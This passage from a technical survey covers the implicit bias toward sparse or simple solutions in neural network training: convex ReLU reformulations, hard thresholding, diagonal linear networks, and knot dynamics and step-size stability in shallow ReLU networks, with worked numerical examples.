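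In the example, training recovers the planted neuron. This follows from the combination (f(0) − 4·f(1) + 3·f(2))/√5, which can be computed for any network f. It equals √5 for the labels, which is also the length of (2, −1). Its absolute value is at most 1 for any single neuron of length 1, and only the planted direction reaches 1. Every network that fits the labels therefore has a penalty of at least √5, and only the planted neuron attains it.

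The planted neuron max(0, 3x − 4) is a counterexample. Of the three inputs, it is active only at x = 2, and it gives the labels 0, 0 and 2. The neuron max(0, 2x − 2) gives the same labels, but its weight vector, bias included, has length 2.83 instead of 5, so weight decay never recovers the planted neuron.

With d inputs, counting the appended 1, N data points in general position have 2·[C(N − 1, 0) + … + C(N − 1, d − 1)] patterns, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For 100 data points this is 200 when d = 2, 9,902 when d = 3 and about 3.8 trillion when d = 10. The time to solve the convex problem grows polynomially with N for a fixed d, but exponentially with d. No exact method can avoid the exponential growth unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

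Pilanci and Ergen therefore also tried a random sample of patterns. On 50 data points with two inputs, most runs of stochastic gradient descent ended with a slightly higher loss than the convex problem, and even a sample of 50 patterns could do better than gradient descent. On five points with one input, gradient descent got stuck when the network had eight neurons, and more runs reached the optimum as the network widened. Nakhleh and Nowak used the same reformulation to extend their result on ℓp penalties to many inputs.

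### Neural isometry

Wang, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *Overparameterized ReLU Neural Networks Learn the Simplest Model*, used the convex problem to find conditions under which the planted network is the only solution. Suppose there is one planted neuron with weights w*, and let ŵ be w* scaled to length 1. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the data points, and D the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each point where the planted neuron is on and a 0 for the others. The neural isometry condition is

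‖XᵀDⱼDX(XᵀDX)⁻¹ŵ‖ < 1 for every other pattern Dⱼ.

The vector c = DX(XᵀDX)⁻¹ŵ assigns a number to each data point, as the combination with 1, −4 and 3 did above. Its correlation with the planted block is ŵ, which has length 1, and the condition requires its correlation with every other block to be shorter than 1. If w is any solution of Aw = y, then c·y is at most the sum of the lengths of w's blocks, with equality only if the other blocks are zero. Since c·y equals the length of w*, every other solution has a larger penalty. The irrepresentability condition, a standard requirement for the lasso in linear models, has the same form with single columns in place of blocks.

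The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the three-point example, c is (0, −4, 3)/√5 and its correlation with the block "on at 2" has length 3, yet the planted neuron is the only solution. That correlation points in the direction (2, 1), but a neuron with those weights would be on at all three points, not only at 2. The isometry condition does not include the requirement that a neuron's weights determine where it is on. It is therefore a condition for a gated ReLU network, in which a separate vector decides where each neuron is on.

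The clearest results concern a planted linear function, y = w*·x, and a network with a skip connection that weight decay also penalises. Wang and colleagues proved that if the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers and N > 2d, the planted function is the unique solution with high probability, however many neurons the network has.

The factor 2 comes from the probability that all data points lie on one side of a hyperplane through the origin. If they do, a neuron can be on at every point, and it then matches a linear function on the data. Flipping the sign of a Gaussian data point doesn't change its distribution, so each of the 2^N lists of ons and offs is equally likely to be a pattern that some neuron can produce. The probability that the all-on list is possible is therefore the number of possible patterns divided by 2^N. For d = 10 this is 91% with 15 data points, 50% with 20 and 3% with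 30. For d = 100 it is above 99.99% with 150 points and below 0.1% with 250. Basis pursuit with random measurements has a similarly abrupt phase transition between failure and success.

With between d and 2d data points, ordinary least squares recovers w* exactly, but the network can fail to. If all the labels are positive, the network can fit them using the weights w* in either the skip connection or a single ReLU neuron, with the same penalty. But for a new input with w*·x = −1, the skip connection gives −1 and the neuron gives 0.

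This failure is rarer than the threshold suggests. Wang and colleagues also proved that when the labels have both signs, the linear function remains the unique solution for between d and 2d data points. If w* is chosen before the data, the labels of 15 Gaussian data points all share one sign with probability 1 in 16,384. A gated network, however, fails for every w* whenever the all-on pattern is possible, because that pattern's block is identical to the skip connection's.

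For ordinary networks, the proof that a planted ReLU neuron can be recovered covers only the limit in which N grows and d stays fixed. With a normalisation layer, which rescales each neuron's outputs over the data set to a common length, N > 2d again suffices. Counting equations gives the same number, because the neuron is on at about half of the data points and only those points give equations for its d weights. In experiments with normalised neurons along different coordinate axes, recovery needed about 4d data points for two neurons and 6d for three. Counting equations would give only 2.7d and 3.4d, so more data are needed when it is not known in advance which neurons are on at which data points.

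Wang and colleagues tested when planted linear functions can be recovered by solving the gated problem with randomly sampled patterns, for d from 10 to 100 and N from 10 to 400. For Gaussian data and random w*, recovery became reliable at a value of N between 2d and 3d. They also trained networks of N + 1 neurons using AdamW with a weight decay of 10⁻⁶. The error on new data changed sharply near N = 2d, but the distance between the learned linear part and w* showed no clear transition, which they attribute to local minima.

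When the labels are noisy, the optimal network with a skip connection and normalisation is, for a suitable range of weight decay, still purely linear and close to the planted function. The proof requires at least 1,024 data points per input dimension and noise at most a fourteenth the size of the signal.

### Iterative hard thresholding

In the results so far, sparse means few neurons. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci (2025), in *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks*, instead assume that most of the individual hidden weights are zero, so that each neuron uses only a few inputs. They treat w in y = Aw as an ordinary sparse vector and recover it with iterative hard thresholding, an algorithm from compressed sensing. Each step is

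w ← H(w + η·Aᵀ(y − Aw)),

which takes a gradient step of size η on the squared error and then applies H, which keeps the s̃ entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. With s̃ = 2, for example, H turns (3, −0.4, 1.2) into (3, 0, 1.2). Soft-thresholding would also shrink the entries that survive.

The guarantee assumes Gaussian inputs and one of two kinds of planted network. In the first, every neuron has the same number k of nonzero hidden weights, each equal to 1 or −1, and the output weights can take any value. In the second, each neuron has between a set minimum and k nonzero hidden weights, which can take any value, and the output weights are 1 or −1. These assumptions ensure with high probability that every neuron is on for at least a fixed fraction of the data points, and that any two patterns differ on at least another fixed fraction, γ.

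With real-valued weights, a list of every pattern would violate the second property, because turning a weight vector just past one data point changes the pattern only at that point. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci therefore draw weight vectors at random and argue that the resulting patterns include the planted ones and come from well-separated directions.

Under these conditions the algorithm converges to the planted weights, and its error shrinks by a constant factor per step. The number of entries it keeps, s̃, must be at least 32 times the number s of nonzero planted weights, and larger still if some columns of A are strongly correlated.

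Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci call the required number of data points, N, modest because it must exceed 4k and a term that depends on the set of allowed weight vectors, but need not grow with the total number of weights. Their central lemma requires much more data. Its lower bound on how well A separates sparse vectors is roughly 1 − √(1 − γ) − q/N^(1/4), where q is the number of columns considered. The theorem uses q = 2s̃ + s, which is at least 65s. For five nonzero weights, q is at least 325, and even if any two patterns differ on half of the data, the bound is positive only when N exceeds 1.5 trillion. The required N grows like s⁴, while the number of measurements needed in compressed sensing grows like s·log(d/s).

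The algorithm does far better in practice, although the practical version differs from the one in the theorem. It starts from a small random set of patterns, keeps exactly s entries and updates the patterns as the weights change. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci tested these updates on a planted network with 100 inputs, ten neurons and a budget of 500 nonzero weights. When the algorithm updated the patterns at least every four steps, it matched the planted network to machine precision within 100 steps. When it kept the initial patterns throughout, the typical error was about a tenth of the largest output. Updating the patterns therefore replaces the complete list, which is too long to use, but the theorem doesn't cover these updates.

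They compared the hard thresholding algorithm with iterative magnitude pruning, which trains a full network, then repeatedly removes the smallest weights, resets the others to their initial values and retrains. With ten neurons and 100 nonzero weights, hard thresholding distinguished handwritten zeros from ones with 99.2% accuracy in 1.7 seconds. Pruning took 20.6 seconds and reached 50%, which is chance level. On all ten digits, with ten neurons and 1,000 nonzero weights, hard thresholding was more accurate (88.7% against 77.7%) but slower (219 seconds against 69).

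Hard thresholding also needs less memory, because it stores only the nonzero weights and their positions. For a network with 784 input pixels and 100 neurons, pruning starts from 78,500 weights, while hard thresholding with s = 100 stores only 100 weights. Hard thresholding also computes the blocks of A one at a time, so it never holds the whole matrix in memory.

### How far the comparison with compressed sensing holds

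In compressed sensing, an engineer designs the measurements and can make them random, whereas a network's matrix A comes from its training data. The theorems rely on Gaussian inputs, but photographs and medical records do not resemble independent Gaussian numbers. Even with Gaussian inputs, the entries of A are far from independent, because every block reuses the same N·d numbers.

Many columns of A are therefore nearly equal. For example, two patterns on 1,000 data points might differ at a single point, with one on at 500 points and the other at 499. After scaling to length 1, their columns for the same input have an inner product of about 0.999, so the squared length of their difference is about 0.002. The restricted isometry property with constant δ would require this squared length to be at least 2(1 − δ), so δ would have to be about 0.999 or more. That is far above 0.71, the level below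 which basis pursuit is guaranteed to recover the signal. In the three-point matrix, the first columns of the blocks "on at 0, 1, 2" and "on at 1, 2" are identical, since both are (0, 1, 2).

The number of columns affects the computation more than the amount of data needed. A computer would have to search all 3.8 trillion blocks, but the number of random measurements needed in compressed sensing grows with the logarithm of the number of columns, and the natural logarithm of 3.8 trillion is only 29. However, the argument for this logarithmic growth assumes that the columns are close to perpendicular, and the columns for neighbouring patterns are not.

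Nearly equal columns do less harm if the aim is to recover the function, because swapping one column for a near copy changes the recovered weights but barely changes the network's outputs. Wang and colleagues' experiment with AdamW fits this, since the test error had a transition and the distance between the weights did not.

### The same function from different weights

A network's weights can remain ambiguous even when it computes exactly the right function. For any vector u, max(0, u·x) − max(0, −u·x) = u·x, so two neurons can represent the linear function x1 with u = (1, 0). Four neurons can also represent it as the sum of two such pairs, with u = (0.5, 0.5) and u = (0.5, −0.5), but none of the four points along the planted direction. Weight decay would remove this ambiguity because it favors the smaller path norm, which is 2 for the two neurons and 2.83 for the four.

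In *When Both Layers Learn*, Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026) studied this target using gradient descent with no penalty. For Gaussian inputs and a network with two neurons, they proved that gradient descent from small random weights converges to the planted direction a in one neuron and −a in the other, after scaling by the output weights. This requires only a constant times d data points, but the two output weights must start with opposite signs. In experiments, training got stuck when they started with the same sign, which happens half the time if the signs are random.

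The loss has infinitely many other stationary points where gradient descent could stop. At each one, the weight vectors of both neurons point in the same direction, and their lengths differ by the length of a. The network then computes only one half of the target, either max(0, a·x) or −max(0, −a·x). The proof shows that gradient descent avoids these points when the initial weights are small.

With four neurons, gradient descent typically reached zero error and recovered the function, but no single neuron lined up with a or −a. Instead, the neurons with positive output weights added up to a, and those with negative output weights added up to −a.

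*Provable Identifiability of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks via LASSO Regularization* (Li, Wang and Ding, 2023) gives conditions under which the weights themselves are identifiable. The method minimises the sum of the absolute values of the hidden weights among all networks whose mean squared error on the data is at most the noise level σ². The result requires Gaussian inputs, output weights of 1 or −1, and a fitted network with as many neurons as the planted one. Any two planted weight vectors must also point in sufficiently different directions, and opposite directions do not count as different. This excludes the pairs in the linear example, which can trade weights without changing the function.

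If the planted network has at most s nonzero hidden weights, the estimate matches its weights and biases up to the order of the neurons, with an error proportional to σ, so the match is exact without noise. The proof shows that if two networks' weights differ even after their neurons are matched as well as possible, their outputs differ by a corresponding amount. The lower bound in the restricted isometry property gives the same kind of guarantee for sparse vectors.

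The number of data points must exceed a constant times s³·r¹³·log⁴(p/δ), where r is the number of neurons, p the number of inputs and δ the allowed probability of failure. This number grows slowly with p, as in compressed sensing, so there can be far more inputs than data points. It grows quickly with r, since r¹³ is 8,192 for two neurons and about 4.5 quadrillion for 16. Li, Wang and Ding treat the number of neurons as small and fixed, so their theorem doesn't cover a large network trained on the output of a small one.

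Their experiments tested whether training identifies the relevant inputs, which is easier than recovering every weight. The 500 data points came from a planted network of 16 neurons that used 10 of 100 inputs. Without noise, networks trained with an ℓ1 penalty on the hidden weights selected all 10 relevant inputs and, on average, 0.75 irrelevant ones, while the lasso for linear models selected 8.3 relevant and 10.4 irrelevant inputs. With noise of standard deviation 5, the networks selected 7.8 relevant and 12.3 irrelevant inputs.

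## Diagonal linear networks: gradient descent that finds sparse solutions with no penalty

Basis pursuit, weight decay and hard thresholding all build sparsity into the problem through a penalty or a limit on the number of nonzero entries. Gradient descent can also find sparse solutions of y = Ax when it minimises only the squared error ½‖Ax − y‖². If we run it on x itself, starting from zero, it converges to the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm. But if we write every entry of x as a product of two or more numbers and run gradient descent on those numbers from small initial values, it ends close to a solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm.

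With two factors, x_i = w_i·u_i, this is a two-layer network. It multiplies input i by u_i and then by w_i, without mixing it with the other inputs, and adds up the results. The weight matrices are therefore diagonal, and the activation function is the identity. The rows of A are the training inputs and the entries of y are the targets. Such a diagonal linear network computes only linear functions, whatever its depth, but theorists can work out its training exactly.

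Weight decay would explain a preference for a small ℓ1 norm. By the balancing argument, the smallest value of (u_i² + w_i²)/2 for a given product x_i = u_i w_i is |x_i|, so the penalty would be λ times the ℓ1 norm of x. Without a penalty, the preference comes from the initialization.

If both factors start equal and positive, they stay equal, and x_i = u_i² cannot become negative. The usual remedy is to set x_i = u_i² − v_i², which is still a product of two numbers, u_i + v_i and u_i − v_i. Every u_i² and v_i² starts at the same value α, so x starts at zero.

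### Useful entries run ahead

In the limit of very small steps, gradient descent becomes a continuous process called gradient flow. Let r_i be the inner product of the i-th column of A with the residual y − Ax, which measures how fast the error falls as x_i increases. Under gradient flow, u_i² changes at rate 4·r_i·u_i² and v_i² at rate −4·r_i·v_i², so each grows or shrinks in proportion to its own size. When gradient flow runs directly on x, x_i changes at rate r_i, regardless of its size.

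In the equation x1 + 2·x2 = 2, the residual starts at 2, so r1 = 2 and r2 = 4. At first u1² grows like α·e^(8t) and u2² like α·e^(16t). If α = 0.0001, u2² has to grow 10,000-fold to reach 1, while u1² grows 100-fold and reaches 0.01. By then the residual is almost zero and both stop growing, near (0.01, 0.995). Gradient descent on x itself also moves x2 twice as fast as x1, but it ends at (0.4, 0.8), where x2 is only twice as large.

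With a large initialization, the multiplicative updates act almost like additive ones. If α = 100, the flow reaches x2 = 0.8 by moving u2² from 100 to about 100.4 and v2² to about 99.6. These values multiply the gradient in their own updates, and they stay nearly constant, so the entries of x move as they would in a linear model. This behavior is called the kernel regime.

### The quantity that the flow minimises

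Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, found the exact function that the flow minimises for every starting size. Let R_i be the total of r_i accumulated over training. Then u_i² = α·e^(4R_i) and v_i² = α·e^(−4R_i), so

x_i = 2α·sinh(4R_i), or 4R_i = arsinh(x_i/(2α)).

Every r_i comes from the same residual, so the R_i together form a combination of the rows of A. When training ends, x therefore satisfies Ax = y, and the numbers arsinh(x_i/(2α)) also form a combination of the rows of A. Those are the optimality conditions for minimising, among all solutions of Ax = y, the sum over the entries of

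q(x_i) = x_i·arsinh(x_i/(2α)) − √(x_i² + 4α²) + 2α,

because the derivative of q is arsinh(x_i/(2α)). Since q is strictly convex, there is only one minimiser.

When |x_i| is much smaller than α, q is close to x_i²/(4α), so a large start gives the smallest ℓ2 norm. When |x_i| is much larger than α, q is close to

|x_i|·ln(1/α) + |x_i|·(ln|x_i| − 1).

As α shrinks, the term with ln(1/α) outgrows the other, so the sum approaches a multiple of the ℓ1 norm, but only slowly because the logarithm grows slowly.

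Woodworth and colleagues assumed that the flow reaches a solution. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2023), in *More is Less*, proved that it always does, if a solution exists, for any number of factors. They use a Bregman divergence, which measures the distance from x to a solution z as the gap, at z, between a convex function and its tangent plane taken at x. With a suitable convex function, this distance falls at the same speed for every solution z, proportional to the loss. The solution closest at the start therefore stays closest, and the flow ends there. The same argument with the ordinary squared distance shows why gradient descent on x itself ends at the nearest solution.

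The norm depends on how we write x. If x_i is a product of D equal positive factors, x_i changes at speed D²·r_i·x_i^(2−2/D), which is independent of x_i for D = 1 and proportional to x_i for D = 2. Chou, Maly and Stöger (2023), in *How to induce regularization in linear models*, studied values of D between 1 and 2 by setting x_i = sign(z_i)·|z_i|^(2/p) with p between 1 and 2. They proved that a small start leads to a solution whose ℓp norm is close to the smallest possible, as long as no entry of the flow pauses. For p = 1.5, the example ends near (0.22, 0.89), which has no zeros.

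### How small the start has to be

Early guarantees required extremely small starting values, whose scale is α. With d = 1,000 unknowns and a smallest possible ℓ1 norm of 1, the bound of Woodworth and colleagues requires α below e^(−20,000) to guarantee an ℓ1 norm within 10% of the smallest. The bound in *More is Less* raises this threshold to about 5·10^(−37).

Matt and Stöger (2025) showed in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks* that if the least ℓ1 solution g is unique, the distance from the endpoint of the flow to g shrinks like α^(1−ϱ) with two factors and like α with three or more. They also proved matching lower bounds, so these rates are exact. As before, α is the starting size of each product, not of each factor.

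A small move along the null space of A can lower the ℓ1 norm on the positions where g is nonzero, but it raises the norm on the other positions. The number ϱ is the largest possible ratio of the decrease to the increase, and it is below 1 because g is the only minimiser. In the example, g = (0, 1), and a move along the null space by (2, −1) lowers the norm by 1 at the second position and raises it by 2 at the first, so ϱ = 1/2 and the distance shrinks like √α.

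The flow ends at the following solutions of x1 + 2·x2 = 2.

| Starting size α | Two factors | Three factors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | (0.400, 0.800) | (0.400, 0.800) |
| 1 | (0.394, 0.803) | (0.387, 0.806) |
| 0.01 | (0.097, 0.952) | (0.041, 0.980) |
| 0.0001 | (0.010, 0.995) | (0.0007, 0.9997) |

The gap widens when two columns of A are almost equally useful. For x1 + 1.1·x2 = 2, the minimum-ℓ1 solution is (0, 1.82) and ϱ is 0.91. With two factors and α = 0.0001, the flow ends at about (0.55, 1.31). Reducing x1 to 0.01 requires an α of about 3·10^(−25) with two factors, but only about 10^(−5) with three.

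The larger start does not make training faster. The flow leaves the neighbourhood of zero slowly because zero is a saddle point of the loss, where the gradient vanishes. The escape time grows like ln(1/α) with two factors and like α^(−1/3) with three. In the example with 1.1, x2 takes about 6.5 units of time to grow in both of the networks that bring x1 down to 0.01.

Matt and Stöger confirmed their rates on random problems with 300 unknowns, 60 Gaussian measurements and five nonzero entries. They computed the endpoints with mirror descent, which has the same limit as the flow. When they added noise to the measurements, ϱ moved close to 1, because a vector that fits noisy measurements exactly needs many more nonzero entries. At a noise level of 3%, networks with three or more factors came as close to the true vector as the least ℓ1 solution did, but networks with two factors did not, even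 with α = 10^(−7).

With more than two factors, the relative starting sizes of the factors matter, however small they are. *More is Less* shows that as these sizes shrink, the flow approaches a solution that minimizes a weighted ℓ1 norm, with larger weights on entries that start smaller. For three equal factors, the weight is one over the starting size of a factor. If the factors of x1 start at more than twice the size of those of x2, the flow goes to (2, 0) instead of (0, 1). With two factors, the weights depend only on the logarithms of the starting sizes, and the ratio of these logarithms tends to 1 as the sizes shrink.

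### The order in which entries appear

*Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks under Infinitesimal Initialization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also describes the whole path of the flow as the starting values shrink to zero, extending a result that Pesme and Flammarion proved for two factors in 2023. While all entries are tiny, the residual is constant, and each entry moves at speed |r_i| over a fixed distance that depends on its starting values. The first entry to cover its distance becomes active. The flow then quickly minimises the squared error over the active entries, with the constraint that none of them changes sign. This changes the residual, and so the speeds of the other entries, and the process repeats. After finitely many rounds, Ax = y.

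The path is easiest to follow when the columns of A are orthonormal, as in a wavelet transform, because the entries then do not affect one another. With two factors, an entry whose measured coefficient is c stays near 0 until about time ln(1/α)/(4|c|), then jumps almost at once to c. The three wavelet coefficients that we soft-thresholded earlier were 4.2, 0.42 and −0.28. The second takes ten times as long to jump as the first. If we stop training between those two jumps, we get (4.2, 0, 0), whereas soft-thresholding gave (3.7, 0, 0), so stopping early amounts to hard thresholding.

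*Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (Berthier, 2025) relates the training path to the lasso, which minimises the squared error plus λ times the ℓ1 norm. Training time plays the role of 1/λ. The connection is exact if the lasso solutions satisfy a monotonicity condition as λ changes, and approximate otherwise. With orthonormal columns, we can see the connection by averaging x over training time. If an entry jumps to c > 0 at time ln(1/α)/(4c), its average up to a later time t is c − ln(1/α)/(4t). This is soft-thresholding with a threshold proportional to 1/t.

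### Noise and the number of measurements

Because the flow ends with an ℓ1 norm close to the minimum, the null space property guarantees recovery much as it does for basis pursuit. *More is Less* concludes that the same order of Gaussian measurements, s·log(d/s), is enough, with a recovery error that shrinks as α does. Earlier proofs for factorised gradient descent required on the order of s² measurements, but they covered discrete gradient steps, while the newer proof assumes continuous flow. In simulations, the factorised method succeeded with about as few measurements as basis pursuit, while gradient descent on x itself recovered nothing.

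With noisy measurements, running the flow to the end fits the noise. *Implicit Regularization for Optimal Sparse Recovery* (Vaškevičius, Kanade and Rebeschini, 2019) therefore stops gradient descent early. The noise makes every irrelevant entry grow slowly, so for a while the relevant entries have reached their full size and the irrelevant ones are still negligible. Starting from smaller values makes this period longer. If an irrelevant entry grows at half the rate of a relevant one and both start at 10^(−12), it has reached only 10^(−6) when the relevant entry reaches 1. If both start at 0.01, it has already reached 0.1.

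They proved that, with a suitable step size and stopping time, the squared error is of order k·σ²·log(d)/n, where k is the number of nonzero entries, n the number of measurements and σ the noise level. This is the minimax rate for very sparse vectors, which a well-tuned lasso also reaches. If every nonzero entry stands out clearly from the noise, log(d) becomes log(k), so adding irrelevant unknowns does not worsen the rate. The lasso does not improve in this case, because a threshold high enough to remove the noise in all d entries also shrinks the relevant ones. In simulations of this case, the early-stopped network did as well as a least-squares fit given the positions of the nonzero entries.

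The proof requires a restricted isometry constant so small that n must grow like k², though their simulations suggest that linear growth in k is enough. They also give a version that doubles the step size for entries that are still small, which reduces total computing time to roughly the time needed to read the data.

The 2026 survey by Chou and colleagues nevertheless warns that these methods may not match dedicated algorithms in speed and numerical stability. One remedy it describes is weight normalisation, which trains the weight vector's length and direction separately, with a lower learning rate for the length. For example, if the least ℓ2-norm solution has length 1, the weight vector starts with a squared length of 0.1, and its length learns at a tenth of the normal rate, then the bias towards sparse solutions is as strong as if every factor had started about 28 times smaller.

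### What the model leaves out

Training a diagonal network chooses coefficients for the columns of A but never changes the columns. As a spline example, suppose the columns are the ReLU functions max(0, x − 1), max(0, x − 1.5) and max(0, x − 2), evaluated at the inputs of the four points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). The single neuron 2·max(0, x − 1.5) and the sum of the other two functions tie for the least ℓ1 norm, as they did under weight decay, but the flow ends at neither. If all entries start equal, it gives each function the coefficient 2/3 for every α and any number of factors, because the middle column is the average of the other two and fitting the points requires the outer coefficients to be equal.

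The model therefore predicts sparsity only where the least ℓ1 solution is unique and sparse. If we remove the column with the knot at 1.5, the diagonal network cannot create it, whereas a ReLU network can move a knot there during training. With many inputs, the same problem arises for the directions of ridge functions.

The theory is less complete for linear networks whose weight matrices are full instead of diagonal. The counterpart of a sparse vector is then a low-rank matrix, and the counterpart of the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the singular values. Chou and colleagues report experiments in which networks with three or four layers recovered 20 × 20 matrices of rank 2 from almost as few measurements as the 76 numbers needed to describe such a matrix. The proof that gradient flow minimises the sum of singular values assumes that the measurement matrices commute, which real ones rarely do. For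 two layers, other proofs avoid this assumption but need more measurements than the matrix has free parameters. For three or more layers, the problem is open.

The survey describes a different kind of sparsity for shallow ReLU networks. When the initial weights are small, many neurons turn towards a few shared directions early in training, while the outputs are still close to zero. The approximation behind this result fails once the outputs become large, so the result does not determine which solution training reaches.

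## Gradient descent without a penalty: the effect of initial weights and step size

Unlike a diagonal network, a ReLU network can move its knots during training, and whether it does depends on the size of its initial weights. For example, suppose a wide shallow network with one input is trained by gradient descent on the squared error alone, using the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). Many functions fit these points exactly, and they differ most between the middle two. At x = 1.5, the function that joins the dots equals 0.5, the natural cubic spline equals 0.35 and the single neuron 2·max(0, x − 1.5) equals 0. Weight decay favors neither the function that joins the dots nor the single neuron, since both have a total slope change of 2. The cubic spline has a total of 2.4 because it dips below zero between the first two points.

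### Initial weights and the speed of the knots

Rescaling a neuron's weights against each other leaves its function unchanged, but it changes how the neuron trains. Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, proved that, in the limit of very small steps, the quantity

v² − w² − b²

stays constant for every neuron v·max(0, wx − b). The reason is that scaling v by a small factor changes the output exactly as much as scaling w and b together by the same factor. The loss therefore pushes v² and w² + b² up or down at the same rate. Weight decay on all three parameters would shrink the difference towards zero. Without a penalty, a neuron that starts unbalanced stays unbalanced.

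Sahs, Pyle and colleagues (2020) showed in *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* that the spline's knot b/w moves at a speed proportional to v/w, while the slope change v·w moves at a speed that grows with w² + v². A neuron with slope change 0.5 could have w = 1 and v = 0.5, or w = 10 and v = 0.05. With the second pair of weights, the knot moves 100 times more slowly and the slope change moves about 80 times faster.

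Large input weights and small output weights therefore give the kernel regime, in which the knots barely move, while small input weights and large output weights give the adaptive regime. If a network adds up its neurons' outputs without dividing by the number of neurons, each neuron has to change less to fit the data as the network gets wider. Williams and colleagues showed that very wide networks of this kind end up in the kernel regime.

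### Knots that stay put give a cubic spline

When the knots stay fixed, the network is a linear model in its slope changes, so gradient descent from zero converges to the interpolant with the smallest sum of squared slope changes. If the knots are 0.01 apart, a function with second derivative f″ changes slope by about 0.01·f″ at each knot, so this sum is about 0.01·∫(f″)². As the knots become denser, gradient descent's solution approaches the interpolant with the smallest ∫(f″)², which is the natural cubic spline. On the four points, the spline's second derivative rises from 0 to 1.2 over the first gap, stays at 1.2 over the second and falls back to 0 over the third.

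This result holds only if the starting knots are evenly spread. In general, the network minimises the integral of (f″)²/ρ, where ρ is the density of the starting knots, so it bends most readily where many knots start. If the initial weights and biases are Gaussian with equal variance, the starting knots follow a Cauchy distribution, which is densest at zero. Then 25% of them start between x = 0 and x = 1, about 10% between 1 and 2, and about 4.5% between 2 and 3.

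Sahs and colleagues tested how much this matters by fitting a sine wave, which has as much curvature far from zero as near it. The average test loss was 4.1 with the usual starting weights and 2.3 with knots spread evenly over the data. For a parabola, the losses were similar, at 0.103 and 0.112.

The trained function also depends on the function the network computes before training. Montúfar (2021), in *Implicit Bias in Wide Neural Networks*, describes the trained function as one that fits the data while its difference from the initial function has little weighted curvature. Training therefore adds a smooth correction and leaves any initial spikes in place. Sahs and colleagues started one network with a spiky function and another with a nearly flat one. Both fitted the training data almost perfectly, but the network that started spiky did much worse on new data. Common initialisations give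 flatter initial functions as networks get wider, which helps to explain why very wide networks often fit smoothly.

The match with cubic splines also requires that only the output weights train. In the common set-up where the output is divided by the square root of the width, the input weights also contribute, although each moves very little. Williams and colleagues showed that this adds to the kernel a term that measures slope instead of curvature. The fitted function is still made of cubic pieces but can have corners at the data points.

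### Knots that move gather at data points

In the adaptive regime, the errors at the data points determine how the knots move. If only the knot τ of a neuron v·max(0, x − τ) with v > 0 can move, shifting it left raises the output at every point to its right. Gradient descent therefore moves the knot left if the sum of the errors (target minus output) at those points is positive, and right if it is negative.

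Suppose that the network's output is 0.3 too high at one data point, so the error (target minus output) is −0.3, and that the errors further right add up to +0.2. For a knot just to the left of that point, the errors to its right sum to −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1, so the knot moves right. For a knot just to the right of the point, the sum is +0.2, so the knot moves left. Knots from both sides therefore collect at the data point, and the network forms a corner there. Other errors can make knots move away from the point on both sides, or pass it in one direction. As training changes the errors, a cluster can split or move away.

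Sahs and colleagues trained networks on random data at five scales t of the initial weights, where a large t means large input weights. They measured the average distance from the fit to the function that joins the data points with straight lines, and to the natural cubic spline.

| Scale t | Even knots: distance from linear spline | Even knots: distance from cubic spline | Usual start: distance from linear spline | Usual start: distance from cubic spline |
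|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.251 | 0.326 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| 1 | 0.137 | 0.199 | 0.134 | 0.211 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.117 | 0.132 | 0.209 |
| 10 | 0.122 | 0.034 | 0.115 | 0.088 |
| 100 | 0.159 | 0.030 | 0.161 | 0.056 |

When the knots started evenly spaced, the network came close to the linear spline at scale t = 3 and to the cubic spline at t = 10 and above. At the smallest scales it was close to neither, because the knots clustered at only some of the data points and the network underfitted. With the usual initialization, no scale gave a linear spline. Gradient descent in the adaptive regime therefore tends to connect the data points with straight lines, which is one of the solutions that weight decay allows, but it does so reliably only from a suitable initialization.

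### Step size limits the sharpness of the loss

These results describe the limit of very small steps. With larger steps, gradient descent cannot settle at some solutions, wherever it starts. Near a minimum, the loss along any direction is roughly a parabola with curvature λ, and each step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 15, the factor is −0.5 and the distance shrinks. With λ = 25, it is −1.5, so each step overshoots by more than the last. The minimum is stable only if the largest curvature in any direction, called the sharpness, is at most 2/η.

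Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, turned this limit on the sharpness into a limit on the function. They trained a shallow one-input network on the loss (1/2N)·Σ(f(x_j) − y_j)² and considered solutions that fit all N data points exactly. If such a solution is stable and none of its knots is on a data point, then

∫|f″(x)|·g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2.

The left side is the total variation of the slope, except that a slope change at x counts with a weight g(x). The weight is the smaller of two numbers, one for the data on each side of x. For the right side it is

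P(X > x)² · E[X − x | X > x] · √(1 + E[X | X > x]²),

where X is a data input picked at random, P is the probability and E the average. For the left side, the inequalities and the sign of X − x are reversed. At x = 1.5 in the four-point example, half of the inputs are on the left, at an average distance of 1 and an average position of 0.5. The left side gives 0.25 · 1 · √1.25 ≈ 0.28 and the right side gives 0.67, so g(1.5) = 0.28.

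When the network fits the data exactly, the sharpness is the largest average squared change in the outputs, over the data, per unit change in the parameters. Moving the output bias by one unit changes every output by one unit, so the sharpness is at least 1. A neuron adds to the sharpness if it is active on many data points far from its knot. Mulayoff and colleagues showed that, however the neurons are scaled, the sharpness is at least 1 + 2·∫|f″|g. Stability requires the sharpness to be at most 2/η, so this expression is also at most 2/η. The bound also holds for stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random batch of data at each step.

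In the four-point example, the weighted total ranks the candidates differently from the unweighted one.

| Function | Value at x = 1.5 | Total slope change | Weighted total | Largest step size the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the dots | 0.5 | 2 | 0.26 | 1.32 |
| Natural cubic spline | 0.35 | 2.4 | 0.44 | 1.07 |
| Single neuron | 0 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.94 |

The function that joins the dots has its knots on data points, where the theorem doesn't strictly apply, so the figures for that function use the value of g there. The weighted total favours this function because its knots are further from the centre of the data.

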